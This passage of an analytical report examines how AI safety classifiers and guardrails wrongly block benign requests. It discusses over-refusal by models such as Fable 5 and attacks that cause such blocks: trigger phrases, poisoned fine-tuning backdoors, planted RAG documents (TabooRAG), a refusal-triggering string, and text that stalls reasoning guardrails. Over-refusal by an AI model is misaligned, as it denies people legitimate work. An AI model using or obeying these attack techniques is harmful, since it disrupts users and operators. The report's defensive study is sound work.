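
Willison (2026) relays an account by the security researcher Katie Moussouris of a test in which researchers took code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. In a later explanation of its cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk work, but says its classifiers still block a large fraction of it. The designers may therefore have intended refusals of this kind.

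*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably benign. These requests form what Anthropic calls a "safety margin", so a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches harmless material. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

The same post describes how the margin grew again. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected partners. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests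 more often, but does not say how much more often.

Anthropic lists debugging, incident response and malware reverse engineering among the benign work that the classifiers are not meant to block. Campbell's student teams often met refusals in the last two areas. Outside testers can check the classifiers against a published list like this, because any block of a listed task is a false block by the developer's own standard.

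Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filter. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) says that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and that a retrained classifier reduces biology fallbacks by about 85%. Flagged requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5. If the new classifier still catches what it should, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary. Health questions and clinical tasks benefit most, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback.

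Anthropic defends the original decision by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The argument is strongest for users outside biology, who got the model earlier with little disruption. Biologists were affected most, although the fallback left them no worse off than before the launch unless they had moved their work to Fable 5 expecting its full abilities.

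### Refusal rates in system cards

Developers' published refusal rates are usually far lower than these complaints suggest. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, reports over-refusal on 0.06% of benign test prompts, compared with 0.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 card also describes the model's over-refusal as very low on questions about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

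Both accounts can be true, because a model's trained refusals can be rare while a separate classifier in front of it blocks whole topics. The units also differ. Rates in system cards are per test prompt, while Anthropic's figure of under 5% is per session, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each affected session had one fallback, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests.

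A low overall over-refusal rate can also hide a high rate in one field. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more often. According to its own card, Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. Its safeguards match Fable 5's except that they let users search for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, a method Anthropic says attackers use more. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 less often than those to Fable 5.

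### What a small rate means at a million requests a day

Suppose a service handles one million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of those. The filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests, a rate that would look respectable in a system card:

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 legitimate requests blocked

The filter blocks about 5,095 requests, and only 95 of those blocks (1.9%) are correct. Legitimate requests outnumber harmful ones here by about 10,000 to one. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one legitimate request in 10,500. No guardrail in the *PGuard* comparison comes close to that rate on text prompts. This calculation also covers only one filter, and false blocks add up when a request must pass several.

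The acceptable number of false blocks depends on how much harm each one causes and how much harm the filter prevents. If each harmful request could lead to a serious attack and a false block takes a user a minute to reword, 53 false blocks for every harmful request stopped may be acceptable. The same ratio is unacceptable if the harmful requests are mild insults and the blocked users are nurses checking a dose.

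A second check can reduce false blocks. In one set-up, *PGuard* flagged 0.215% of answers to Alpaca instructions and sent only those to a slower reasoning guardrail, which reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. At these rates, a million harmless answers would produce 2,150 false blocks without the second check and 560 with it. Because the second check covers only flagged answers, it cannot catch harmful ones that the first filter missed.

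A large number of everyday false blocks can also hide an attack. If false blocks occur independently, a daily total of 5,000 typically varies by about 70 (the square root of 5,000) by chance, and real traffic varies more. Suppose an attacker alters the prompt template of one company that sends 200 requests a day, and the filter then blocks 180 of them. The service-wide total rises by less than 4%, which a busy Monday could also cause. But that company normally has one false block a day, so an operator who counts blocks per customer would see the change at once.

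## Safe requests blocked because of injected text

An attacker can cause false blocks by adding text that a safety check reads along with the user's request. The text may enter through a prompt template, a retrieved document, or a conversation history that the application stores and resends with each message. An attacker with access to training data can also change the model.

| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker must control | What stops the request | How long the effect lasts |
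|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | A file on the user's machine, or a template that the user adopts | A guardrail or the model's trained refusal | Until someone restores the template |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples from which the model learns | The model's trained refusal | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Retrieved document | One page or file that the system searches | The model's trained refusal | As long as the system can find the document |
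| Conversation history | Any text that enters the conversation | A classifier outside the model | Until the application removes the text |

### Text in a prompt template

Text added to a template has to cause a block no matter what the user asks. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a single short phrase could do this.

Zhang and colleagues took safe prompts from three public collections, which cover everyday questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. They developed the attack on some of these prompts and scored it on others, to test whether a phrase works on requests the attacker has not seen. The targets were three versions of the Llama Guard filter, the chatbot Vicuna, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In the chatbots, the attack triggers the model's own trained refusal. They ran each attack 20 times and averaged the share of safe prompts it blocked.

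The table gives the results for phrases that had to work on every type of task, with access to the target's parameters (white-box) and without it (black-box).

| Target | Attacker's access | Phrase at the end | Phrase at the start | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | White-box | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | White-box | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | White-box | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
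| Vicuna | White-box | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Black-box | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Black-box | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Black-box | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.8% of safe prompts when a phrase of about 40 characters was added to the end of the request, and 83.5% when phrases were inserted at random positions. The fixed-position results matter more for attacks that edit a template, because templates seldom change and an attacker who can edit one can usually choose where the phrase goes.

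The attack also worked better on short requests, probably because the phrase makes up more of the text that the filter reads. A 40-character phrase is 29% of the combined text when the user writes 100 characters, but only 1.3% when the user writes 3,000. Most of the everyday questions in the test had fewer than 300 characters, while many logic and programming tasks had more than 1,000, so length may largely explain the differences between types of task. The clerk's one-line order would be among the easier requests to block.

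Some of the phrases contained words associated with violence or crime, which could partly explain why the filter blocked the requests. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the end-of-request test with a list of toxic words banned. The success rate fell from 96.3% to 81.3% on the original Llama Guard, but only from 98.8% to 97.6% on Llama Guard 3. The newer filter's false blocks evidently did not depend on the banned words, although related words may have remained.

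GPT-4o did much better, at 15.5%. That figure comes from a black-box attack, so it should be compared with Llama Guard 3's 85.1%, not the 98.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons step by step. This is doubtful because GPT-4o, unlike later reasoning models, does not write a separate analysis before it answers. It may just be better at recognising that a meaningless phrase is irrelevant to the request.

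It is also unclear how many of GPT-4o's refusals were due to the wording of the phrases. To find out, a tester would need to insert harmless text of the same length in the same position as a control. Zhang and colleagues' tables compare attack phrases with one another but include no such control. The missing control hardly matters when a phrase blocks 98.8% of prompts, but it could matter at 12%, because any stray text might make a model refuse occasionally.

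Phrases tuned on one model often failed on another. Those made for Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of prompts, Vicuna 54.8%, the original Llama Guard 27.8% and GPT-4o 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers best between models with a similar design or similar training data. The results for Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4o fit that conclusion, but the phrases worked about twice as well on Vicuna, a chatbot, as on the original Llama Guard, an earlier version of the filter they were made for.

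All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are not estimates for current systems. But newer models are not necessarily safer. Averaged over the seven white-box settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, the attack's success rate rose from 75.5% on the first Llama Guard to 89.5% on the second and 93.2% on the third. Llama Guard's developers may have made each version more sensitive to signs of harm without checking how easily an attacker could fake them.

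#### Two defences that disabled the filter

Zhang and colleagues tried two existing jailbreak defences against the end-of-request attack. One makes random changes to the text before the check, because tuned phrases often stop working when a few characters change. The other adds text optimised to counteract the attacker's. Both defences reduced the number of blocks, but the attack apparently still blocked at least 40% of safe prompts.

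The defenses also made the filters much less useful in normal operation. The share of harmful prompts they detected fell below 30%, and the share of safe prompts they blocked without any attack rose above 10%. An operator who adopted these defenses would permanently lose protection against harmful prompts to reduce the effect of an attack that may never happen.

Protecting the template takes fewer resources. Zhang and colleagues recommend taking ordinary precautions against software flaws and phishing, and manually inspecting the whole pipeline when users notice many failed requests. An operator can also compare the template with a trusted copy, which reveals any change, even if the added words look innocent.

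#### Poisoned fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train models to refuse safe requests. They used only ten poisoned examples, each a safe request followed by a refusal. After this training, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of safe test prompts, while GPT-4o refused 2.3%.

A second version used 20 examples to plant a backdoor triggered by a specific sentence. When the request contained that sentence, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of safe prompts and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. The trigger can be a polite, ordinary sentence, so someone reading the altered template will probably notice nothing wrong. Restoring the original template would end the refusals but leave the backdoor in the model.

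A company that downloads a poisoned dataset is more likely to get ten bad examples mixed in with thousands of good ones, and these results do not show what happens in that case.

#### How realistic is access to the template?

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the template attack with AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models. They set it up to solve math problems with Llama 3 behind Llama Guard 3. After they altered the template, almost every request failed. Public records listed 46 security flaws in the program at the time, most involving improper access to files.

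Template tampering is therefore possible, but someone who can write to the clerk's files could probably also read past orders or change the delivery address. Most criminals would find that more profitable than blocking orders for gas detectors. The attack makes more sense for a saboteur who wants the system to look unreliable, or for someone who shares a doctored template online and waits for others to copy it. Fine-tuning data is also hard to reach from outside, unless the company takes it from a public source.

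### Retrieved documents

Few outsiders can edit a company's template, but anyone can publish a web page or post a review, and many AI systems search such material before they answer. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system looks up the documents most relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker can then block a user by publishing a document that makes the model withhold its answer, without needing access to the user's machine.

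Research on this route goes back to *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024), which calls such texts "blocker documents". The attacker in the paper wants to suppress a particular answer. A restaurant owner, for example, might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. A refusal suits this purpose better than a false answer because it gives the user no claim to check against other sources.

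The attacker in this study can add one document to the collection and edit it repeatedly, but cannot change or delete anyone else's. The attacker doesn't know which model the system uses, but does need the exact wording of the question and permission to query the system many times while improving the document.

Shafran and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of two public collections on six open models. Each system retrieved five documents per question, so the blocker document usually appeared alongside four genuine ones. They counted a question as blocked only if the system had answered it before they added the blocker. Between 28% and 73% of questions were blocked, depending on the model, the search method and the type of refusal they aimed for. Each blocker affected only its target question, because the systems never retrieved it for any other.

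These documents transferred poorly to other models. Those made for one of the six open models blocked at most 19% of questions on another, and at most 13% on larger or commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shafran and colleagues also made documents specifically for three commercial models and tested ten questions on each. These documents blocked three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The attack can therefore work on such models, but ten questions per model are too few to estimate how often.

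#### Are safer models easier to block?

Shafran and colleagues report that models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable. Of the models they compared, Llama 2 7B had the best overall score on the DecodingTrust benchmark and was the easiest to block. A plausible explanation is that an attacker has more ways to trigger a refusal when a model readily classifies text as dangerous. But the comparison covers only three models, one of them in a slightly different version, and the rankings on other safety benchmarks did not consistently match.

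It is safer to conclude that these safety benchmarks do not measure how well a model resists attempts to make it block safe requests. A model can do well on them and still refuse harmless questions when a third-party document contains text suggesting that it should.

#### Defences against the early documents

The optimised blocker documents contained gibberish, which an operator could use to detect them. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 290.64, compared with 15.93 for genuine documents.

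Rewording the question before the search also reduced the share of blocked questions, to between 2% and 16%, because the new wording no longer matched what the attacker had expected. With no attacker involved, between 5% and 14% of the questions that the systems had answered in their original wording went unanswered after rewording. A similar share changed from unanswered to answered.

Retrieving more documents weakened the blocker document's effect, but by different amounts across models. When the number retrieved rose from three to ten, the attack's success rate fell from 72% to 26% on Vicuna 7B but only from 60% to 51% on Llama 2 7B.

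Shafran and colleagues also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two forms of training that teach a model to ignore commands in outside text. StruQ worked against most blocker documents that simply ordered the model to refuse, but in most cases it made optimised documents more successful, raising their success rate from 60% to 80% on one model. SecAlign cut the success rate of optimised documents to between 5% and 20% across three models. Its developers acknowledge that it can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions.

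### TabooRAG

The early blocker documents looked strange, suited only one model, and needed so many trial queries that an operator might notice. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabooRAG, an attack that avoids all three weaknesses. Its documents read like encyclopaedia entries or legal notices and contain no commands. They connect the subject of a harmless question with physical danger, discrimination or a legal restriction, and the model refuses because its own safety rules appear to apply.

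A TabooRAG attacker tests documents on a substitute system with a different model, then publishes one document for each question, without querying the target. This works only if different models refuse for similar reasons. Li and colleagues call this "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers have trained their models to avoid much the same kinds of risk.

They tested 200 questions from each of three public collections on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and averaged five runs. GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply, including its own, was a refusal. People checked 17,300 of these judgements and found that GPT-5.2 had wrongly counted 0.80% of answers as refusals and missed 0.39% of refusals.

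Li and colleagues also tested older attacks in the same set-up, which shows how the 2024 blocker documents perform on later models. The next table gives the share of questions blocked on GPT-5.2 in three question sets (NQ, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA), first without protection and then with Prompt-Guard. Prompt-Guard is a small classifier from Meta that screened new documents for injected commands before they entered the collection. The safety-warning attack, from a 2025 study, combines a warning about the question with an order to refuse.

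| Attack | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA | NQ, screened | MS-MARCO, screened | HotpotQA, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 blocker documents | 21.5% | 19.5% | 25.2% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Safety warning with an order to refuse | 25.0% | 8.5% | 87.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% | 73.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

The 2024 method still blocked about a fifth of the questions on GPT-5.2, but it needed an average of 3,913 model calls to prepare each document, compared with nine for TabooRAG. Screening removed most of the 2024 method's success and nearly all of the safety-warning attack's, but TabooRAG's average success rate across all nine models and three collections fell only from 66.2% to 62.1%.

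In this retest, optimised strings of odd words seem to work less well on newer chatbots. The template attack also relies on such strings, so it may be weaker on those chatbots too. The retest gives no evidence about newer versions of small filters such as Llama Guard, where Zhang and colleagues found the highest rates.

#### Transfer between models

TabooRAG's documents transferred well between models. Documents that Li and colleagues developed on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, blocked 83.3% of the NQ questions on GPT-5.2. Across all pairings of two different models, the blocking rate ranged from 42.3% to 85.2%, compared with at most 19% for the early blocker documents.

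To test their explanation, Li and colleagues examined whether the same documents tended to succeed or fail on all the models, and found that they did far more often than chance would produce. Results from other developers' models predicted well whether a document would block a given model. If one document succeeded on that model and another failed, those results ranked the successful one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on the words in the question and the document did much worse.

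This is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but weaker evidence about its cause. Similar safety training would produce the pattern, but so would differences between the questions, since some subjects are easier to portray as dangerous whichever model is used. In either case, an operator should not expect to escape this kind of attack by switching to another company's model.

#### Did the model refuse, or did it lack the answer?

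Many RAG systems, including Li and colleagues', have the model reply "I don't know" if the retrieved documents do not contain an answer. If the clerk's assistant says that it doesn't know how often to calibrate a sensor, the manual may be missing from the results, which calls for a better search, or the model may have found the answer and declined to give it, which is a false block.

Most earlier tests, including those of Shafran and colleagues, counted any lost answer as a success for the attacker. That is reasonable for measuring availability, because the user gets no answer whatever the cause, but it does not show that a safety mechanism caused the loss.

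To separate the two causes, Li and colleagues took 212 cases in which the model had replied "I don't know" under attack. They deleted only the instruction that prescribed this reply, then asked again with the same question and documents. In 206 cases (97.2%), the model now refused explicitly, so the prescribed wording had made a refusal look like a lack of knowledge.

The check would be stronger with a comparison group of questions whose answers were missing from the documents. Without one, some models may just sound more like they are refusing whenever they lose the stock phrase. A second experiment makes that explanation unlikely. When Li and colleagues added every document known to contain the answer to the material the model read, TabooRAG still blocked 77.8% of the NQ questions on GPT-5.2. Missing information therefore cannot explain most of those failures. Under the same conditions,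 a rival attack that works mainly by crowding out good documents fell from 42.8% to 3.7%.

Li and colleagues excluded questions that the models failed to answer even without an attack. Including them would have raised the attack's success rate on NQ from 76.3% to 87.0% by counting failures that the attack didn't cause. Most of the questions were not borderline, since GPT-5.2 classified 84.7% of the 600 as unrelated to any sensitive subject.

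#### Which defences help?

None of the defences that Li and colleagues tested worked consistently. Rewording the question reduced the attack's success rate on MS-MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8% but had almost no effect on NQ or HotpotQA. A fake-news classifier reduced the rate from 76.3% to 53.7% on NQ and from 94.5% to 76.9% on HotpotQA, but not noticeably on MS-MARCO. Perplexity did not help, because the injected documents scored about the same as genuine ones.

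One approach used GPT-5.2 to check each refusal in a separate step and reject it if the retrieved documents did not support it. This achieved little because the attacker's document supplies a plausible justification for refusing, so the refusal appears well supported. A check of this kind needs some way to judge whether the document is trustworthy.

Some precautions made the attacks more successful. When Prompt-Guard screened everything the system retrieved, not just new uploads, the success rate on MS-MARCO rose from 68.5% to 71.2%, probably because the filter removed genuine documents and left the harmful one. A system prompt that emphasized safety more raised TabooRAG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 61.6% to 81.0%, but lowered it on some other models. Retrieving more documents had weakened the early blockers, but it generally helped TabooRAG because the system became more likely to include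 TabooRAG's document.

The retrieval figures may be the most useful for a defender. On NQ, the system retrieved the attacker's document for 82.4% of questions, and GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76.3% of questions, so the attack succeeded about 93% of the time once the document was retrieved. On MS-MARCO, it succeeded 97% of the time after retrieval. Controls on which sources may enter the collection, and on how highly new or unknown sources can rank, would act before the document reaches the model.

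#### How realistic is a planted document?

This route needs far less access than template tampering. The user notices only that the assistant won't answer. The effect lasts until someone removes the document or the system stops retrieving it. Clearing the user's conversation does not help, because the next search will find the document again.

The attacker still has to predict the question. Li and colleagues prepared a separate document for each question, so disabling a general assistant would take an enormous number of documents. But an attacker needs only one document to hide the answer to a predictable question, such as whether a certain supplier has had a product recall.

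Li and colleagues also assume that the document is already in the collection. A public search engine may rank an unknown page too low for the assistant to see it, and outsiders cannot add documents to a collection that contains only a company's own manuals. The experiments used test systems built on public data and did not try the attack on a live service. Their high success rates are therefore best read as the risk to a system that already admits outside documents.

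### Refusals that stay in the conversation

The third route relies on how chat applications handle memory. A language model does not remember earlier messages, so the application normally resends the conversation with each new message. If something in that history triggers a safety check, it can trigger the check again on every later turn, even after the user has changed the subject.

When a classifier stops an answer from one of Anthropic's Claude models partway through, the application receives a special code and must handle an unfinished reply. Anthropic published a string of characters that always caused such a refusal, so that developers could test this without writing a harmful prompt. But the classifier reacted to the string wherever it appeared. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, an attacker could place it in a form field, a retrieved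 document, a tool result or a shared chat.

One occurrence of the string in the conversation history was enough to disable a session until someone removed it. If the clerk's agent had opened a supplier's page containing the string, the order would have failed, and the clerk's next request would have failed too, even if it was about office chairs. If an application had saved the conversation and reloaded it the next day, the refusal would have returned.

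The blogger Aphyr put the string on every page of his website because he was tired of spam written by language models. When he asked Claude about one of his pages, the chat paused with a message that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the chat. But in his tests the string worked only in one type of page formatting, and Claude often missed recent changes to a page because it read a stored copy.

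Aphyr was protecting his own site, but the string would also have ended the conversation for anyone who asked Claude about the site in good faith. Frichette also lists malware that contained the string, presumably to stop analysts from examining the program with Claude. He points out that if a platform uses Claude to check its customers' activity for rule violations, a dishonest customer could insert the string into their own records to make Claude refuse.

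These are demonstrations without a measured success rate. When a string is designed to cause a refusal every time, a demonstration is fairly convincing evidence that the mechanism worked, but it does not show how many applications were exposed or how long their sessions stayed blocked.

#### What has changed since

Frichette reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic had changed the system so that the string no longer triggers the refusal. Anthropic's current documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, does not include the string. A test suite that still relies on it will wrongly report that an application handles refusals well, because no refusal will occur.

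Refusals of this type still persist, which is what made the string so disruptive. Anthropic tells developers that they must reset the conversation after any such refusal, either by removing or rewording the turn that caused it or by clearing the whole history, and that continuing without a reset "will result in continued refusals". An attacker who found other text that reliably triggers the classifier could therefore still cause a lasting block, although finding such text is harder than copying the string from a manual.

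Clearing the whole history is the simplest remedy, but the user loses the work in that session. Removing one turn preserves more, if the application can identify which turn caused the block. In an agent's history, that turn may be a tool result the user never saw. If the agent opens the same page again, the injected text returns, so the application also has to record which source to avoid.

The refusals are easy to overlook in monitoring. Microsoft's content filter rejects a prompt with an error code, but Anthropic returns this type of refusal as a successful response (HTTP 200) with a field that gives the reason for stopping. A refused request in a batch also counts as succeeded. Anthropic therefore advises developers to track refusals separately and retry the refused requests on a different model.

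Frichette suggests similar precautions, including short histories and an alarm for sudden rises in refusals. He also recommends deleting the known string from all incoming text. That would have stopped the copied string, but it wouldn't stop ordinary prose like TabooRAG's, which has no fixed wording to search for.

While it worked, this route was the easiest of the three to use. The attacker only had to put the string in some text that Claude would read, and did not need to access the victim's files, tune the attack or know the question. It was also the easiest to close, because one company controlled both the string and the classifier it triggered.

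## Safety checks made slow and expensive

An attacker can deny service by making a safety check so slow that its verdict comes too late, even if the verdict itself doesn't change. Reasoning guardrails are the easiest to slow down because they write an analysis before giving a verdict, and a language model's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of its output.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the guardrail's place in an agent makes this worse. The agent has to wait for the guardrail before every action, so one piece of text can delay a task many times. The guardrail also reads web pages, files and tool results that outsiders wrote. Suppose the supplier's page contains text that lengthens each check from one second to 35, and the clerk's order takes 15 steps. The checks then take almost nine minutes instead of 15 seconds. If the guardrail correctly allows every step, an evaluation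 that scores only its verdicts would record 15 correct answers, even if the order went in too late.

The same applies when a guardrail is right to block. If it spends 12 minutes on a malicious page before it stops the agent, the operator still pays for 12 minutes of computing.

### The amplification ratio

The usual measure of such a slowdown is the amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = cost or delay of the check under test ÷ cost or delay of the same check on a length-matched benign input

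The baseline page has to be as long as the test page because a guardrail takes longer to check a long page than a short one, even when both are harmless. Suppose a guardrail writes 1,000 characters of analysis about a short product page. The page's owner adds a long, harmless returns policy, and the analysis grows to 2,000 characters. When test text of the same length replaces the policy, the analysis grows to 40,000 characters. The amplification ratio is 40,000 ÷ 2,000 = 20. A tester who used the short page as the baseline would report 40, wrongly attributing to the content a doubling caused by length alone.

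Two reasonable baselines can give different ratios. Zhou and colleagues report a ratio of 27.7 for a guardrail that generated 61,981 characters under attack. Elsewhere they give 1,984 characters as the length-matched baseline for the same guardrail, which would make the ratio 31.2.

Tokens are the better unit for estimating a bill, and seconds for judging whether a verdict will meet its deadline. In the web-agent test, the number of tokens rose by a factor of 39.3 but the delay by a factor of only 27.6, probably because part of each check's running time does not depend on how much text the guardrail generates.

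### From sponge examples to guardrails

Attacks of this kind are older than chatbots. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov and colleagues (2020) designed inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible, and increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), in its review of this work, describes one such input that increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Shumailov and colleagues recommended that designers plan for the worst-case energy use of their hardware, not the average. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models that reason before they answer. They hid a demanding, unrelated problem in a document, and the model worked on it before answering the user's question. On one set of questions, OpenAI's o1 wrote 46 times as many reasoning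 tokens and still answered everything correctly, so a user would have noticed only the delay. The altered input was about three times as long as the original, but that probably explains little of the increase. *OverThink* has several successors, including *CODE* (2026), which plants material that increases computation in the collection that a retrieval system searches.

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues targeted the guardrail that checks a model's actions, rather than the model itself. They tried six earlier methods, including OverThink, on a guardrail built on Claude 3.5 Haiku. None increased its reasoning by more than a factor of 1.2. A guardrail's instructions tell it only to judge an action, so it inspects an unrelated puzzle in a web page instead of solving it. The researchers' own text resembled the guardrail's task, and the guardrail followed it as if it were part of the safety analysis.

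They tested this text on eight models acting as guardrails, using tasks from three agent benchmarks and two methods of producing the text. The table shows each model's range across the six combinations of benchmark and method.

| Guardrail model | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Most text written (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard-8B | 39.9 | 50.2 | 47,736 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.0 | 26.3 | 521,697 |
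| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.5 | 63.4 | 80,803 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 38,644 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 13.2 | 33.8 | 56,117 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.5 | 27.7 | 61,981 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4 | 24.4 | 19,987 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.8 | 23.9 | 28,872 |

Zhou and colleagues developed the text on TS-Guard-8B, and it transferred well to the other seven models. Even the lowest ratio in the table is 13.2, so an attacker would not need to know which model a company uses as its guardrail.

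A guardrail with a higher ratio is not always more expensive to run. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest ratio, but Qwen3.5-9B generated more than six times as much text at its peak because its analyses are long even on harmless input. Operators comparing guardrails should record the total amount of text as well as the ratio.

In 20 of the 48 combinations of model and setting, the guardrail repeated itself more than ten times in a loop and stopped only at the limit on output length. A higher limit would have produced higher ratios, so the ratios from these runs, and any ordinary average of them, understate the effect.

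The comparison with earlier methods covers only Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhou and colleagues ran the earlier methods themselves and had to rebuild two, partly because the original code was not public. A better reproduction might have raised the 1.2 somewhat, but probably not close to 27.7. A team that tests its guardrail only with material from OverThink and similar studies would therefore wrongly conclude that attackers cannot slow it down.

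Two obvious precautions did not help. Zhou and colleagues replaced the guardrail's instructions with those of two other published designs, but the ratio stayed above 20 on the three models they tried. They also ran the text through a prompt-injection classifier, which put the probability of an attack below 0.1%. Similarly, none of three guardrail products flagged the different text that Kumar and colleagues used. As with TabooRAG's documents, the filters had little to detect because the text was fluent prose.

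### Delays in working agents

Zhou and colleagues then tested four complete agent systems and compared several injection channels in two of them. One was OpenHands, an open-source programming agent in which the same model proposes each action and rates its risk. The other was a group of agents built with the LangGraph framework, with a separate guardrail checking the messages between them. The table gives the increase in tokens.

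| System | Injection channel | Average increase | Highest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming agent | README file | 25.9× | 36.3× |
| Programming agent | Configuration file | 11.9× | 20.7× |
| Programming agent | Comment in the code | 5.5× | 13.2× |
| Group of agents | Tool result | 9.7× | 115.8× |
| Group of agents | Message from another agent | 7.2× | 115.2× |
| Group of agents | Shared memory | 4.3× | 40.3× |
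| Group of agents | User's instruction | 1.6× | 4.1× |

Text in the README, the introductory file of a code repository, did the most damage, probably because the agent reads it early and it then stays in the record for every later risk rating. It also remains in the repository, where it can slow down the next developer's agent. In the group of agents, text from tool results and other agents had far more effect than text in the user's instruction. A test that puts all the attack text in the user's prompt would miss most of the problem.

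The maxima are far above the averages, so a few extreme runs may dominate the averages. If the average for tool results covers all 25 tasks in the test, the one run at 115.8 contributes nearly half of the total. The increase also varied by subject, averaging 12.3 times for healthcare tasks and 1.3 times for legal ones. The study's headline figure, a 148-fold increase in delay, comes from one check that took 730.8 seconds. The average increase in delay for that channel was eightfold.

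The results for the programming agent have weaker support. Zhou and colleagues describe a 20-task test, but the results table gives counts out of three tasks for each channel, so the averages may rest on very few runs. They also say that a poisoned README raises checking time from 138 seconds to over 59 minutes per task. The 59-minute figure appears to be a projection, since 138 seconds times 25.9 is just under an hour. It assumes that delay rises as fast as the number of tokens, which did not happen in the web-agent test.

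Under attack, the programming agent also gave medium and high risk ratings to legitimate actions, though it rated no action as high-risk in normal operation. A system that stops risky actions would block them, so the same text can both slow a check and make it inaccurate.

#### The web agent

For the web agent, the researchers built a small online shop and hid text on its pages that the guardrail would read but human visitors could not see. Across ten shopping tasks, the average delay per step rose from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds, and the number of tokens per task rose from 793 to 31,203. The baseline was the same shop without the hidden text, and its pages were not padded to match the added length, so some of the increase may be due to length.

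The agent completed five of the ten tasks on the clean shop and four under attack, a difference that could easily be chance. With no strict deadline, the attack mainly delayed the work, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have shown almost no effect.

The checkout task was the slowest, with 1,310.8 seconds of checks over 15 steps. Zhou and colleagues call this a 131-fold increase, which implies that the checks normally take about ten seconds in total. At the average of 1.28 seconds per step, ten seconds covers only about eight steps, so the task may have taken more steps under attack. If so, the delay per step grew less than 131-fold. Either way, the checks on a customer's purchase took about 22 minutes instead of ten seconds.

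Zhou and colleagues warn that replacing the guardrail with a more capable model may make matters worse, because such models follow the injected text more faithfully, but their results do not consistently support this. The text for the web agent multiplied the delay by 27.6 on GPT-4o-mini, but by only 6.9 on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 2.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, even though they had developed the text on Qwen. An operator would have to test a new guardrail model to know whether it is an improvement.

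#### The desktop agent

In the desktop test, the number of tokens ShieldAgent's three checks wrote per action rose from 504 to 9,284, and the time rose from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds. This result needs more caution than the others because the injected text alone did not overcome ShieldAgent's training to stop after a short analysis. The researchers had to force the model to keep writing past the point where it would have stopped, which an outsider who can only publish a web page cannot normally do. Two of the three checks then ran until they reached the 4,096-token cap.

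The more useful finding for a defender may be that ShieldAgent resisted the text until someone interfered with the software running it. Training a guardrail to give short verdicts could be a good defence, but the guardrail may lose some of the careful judgement that reasoning is meant to provide. Zhou and colleagues did not measure that loss.

### When agents share a guardrail

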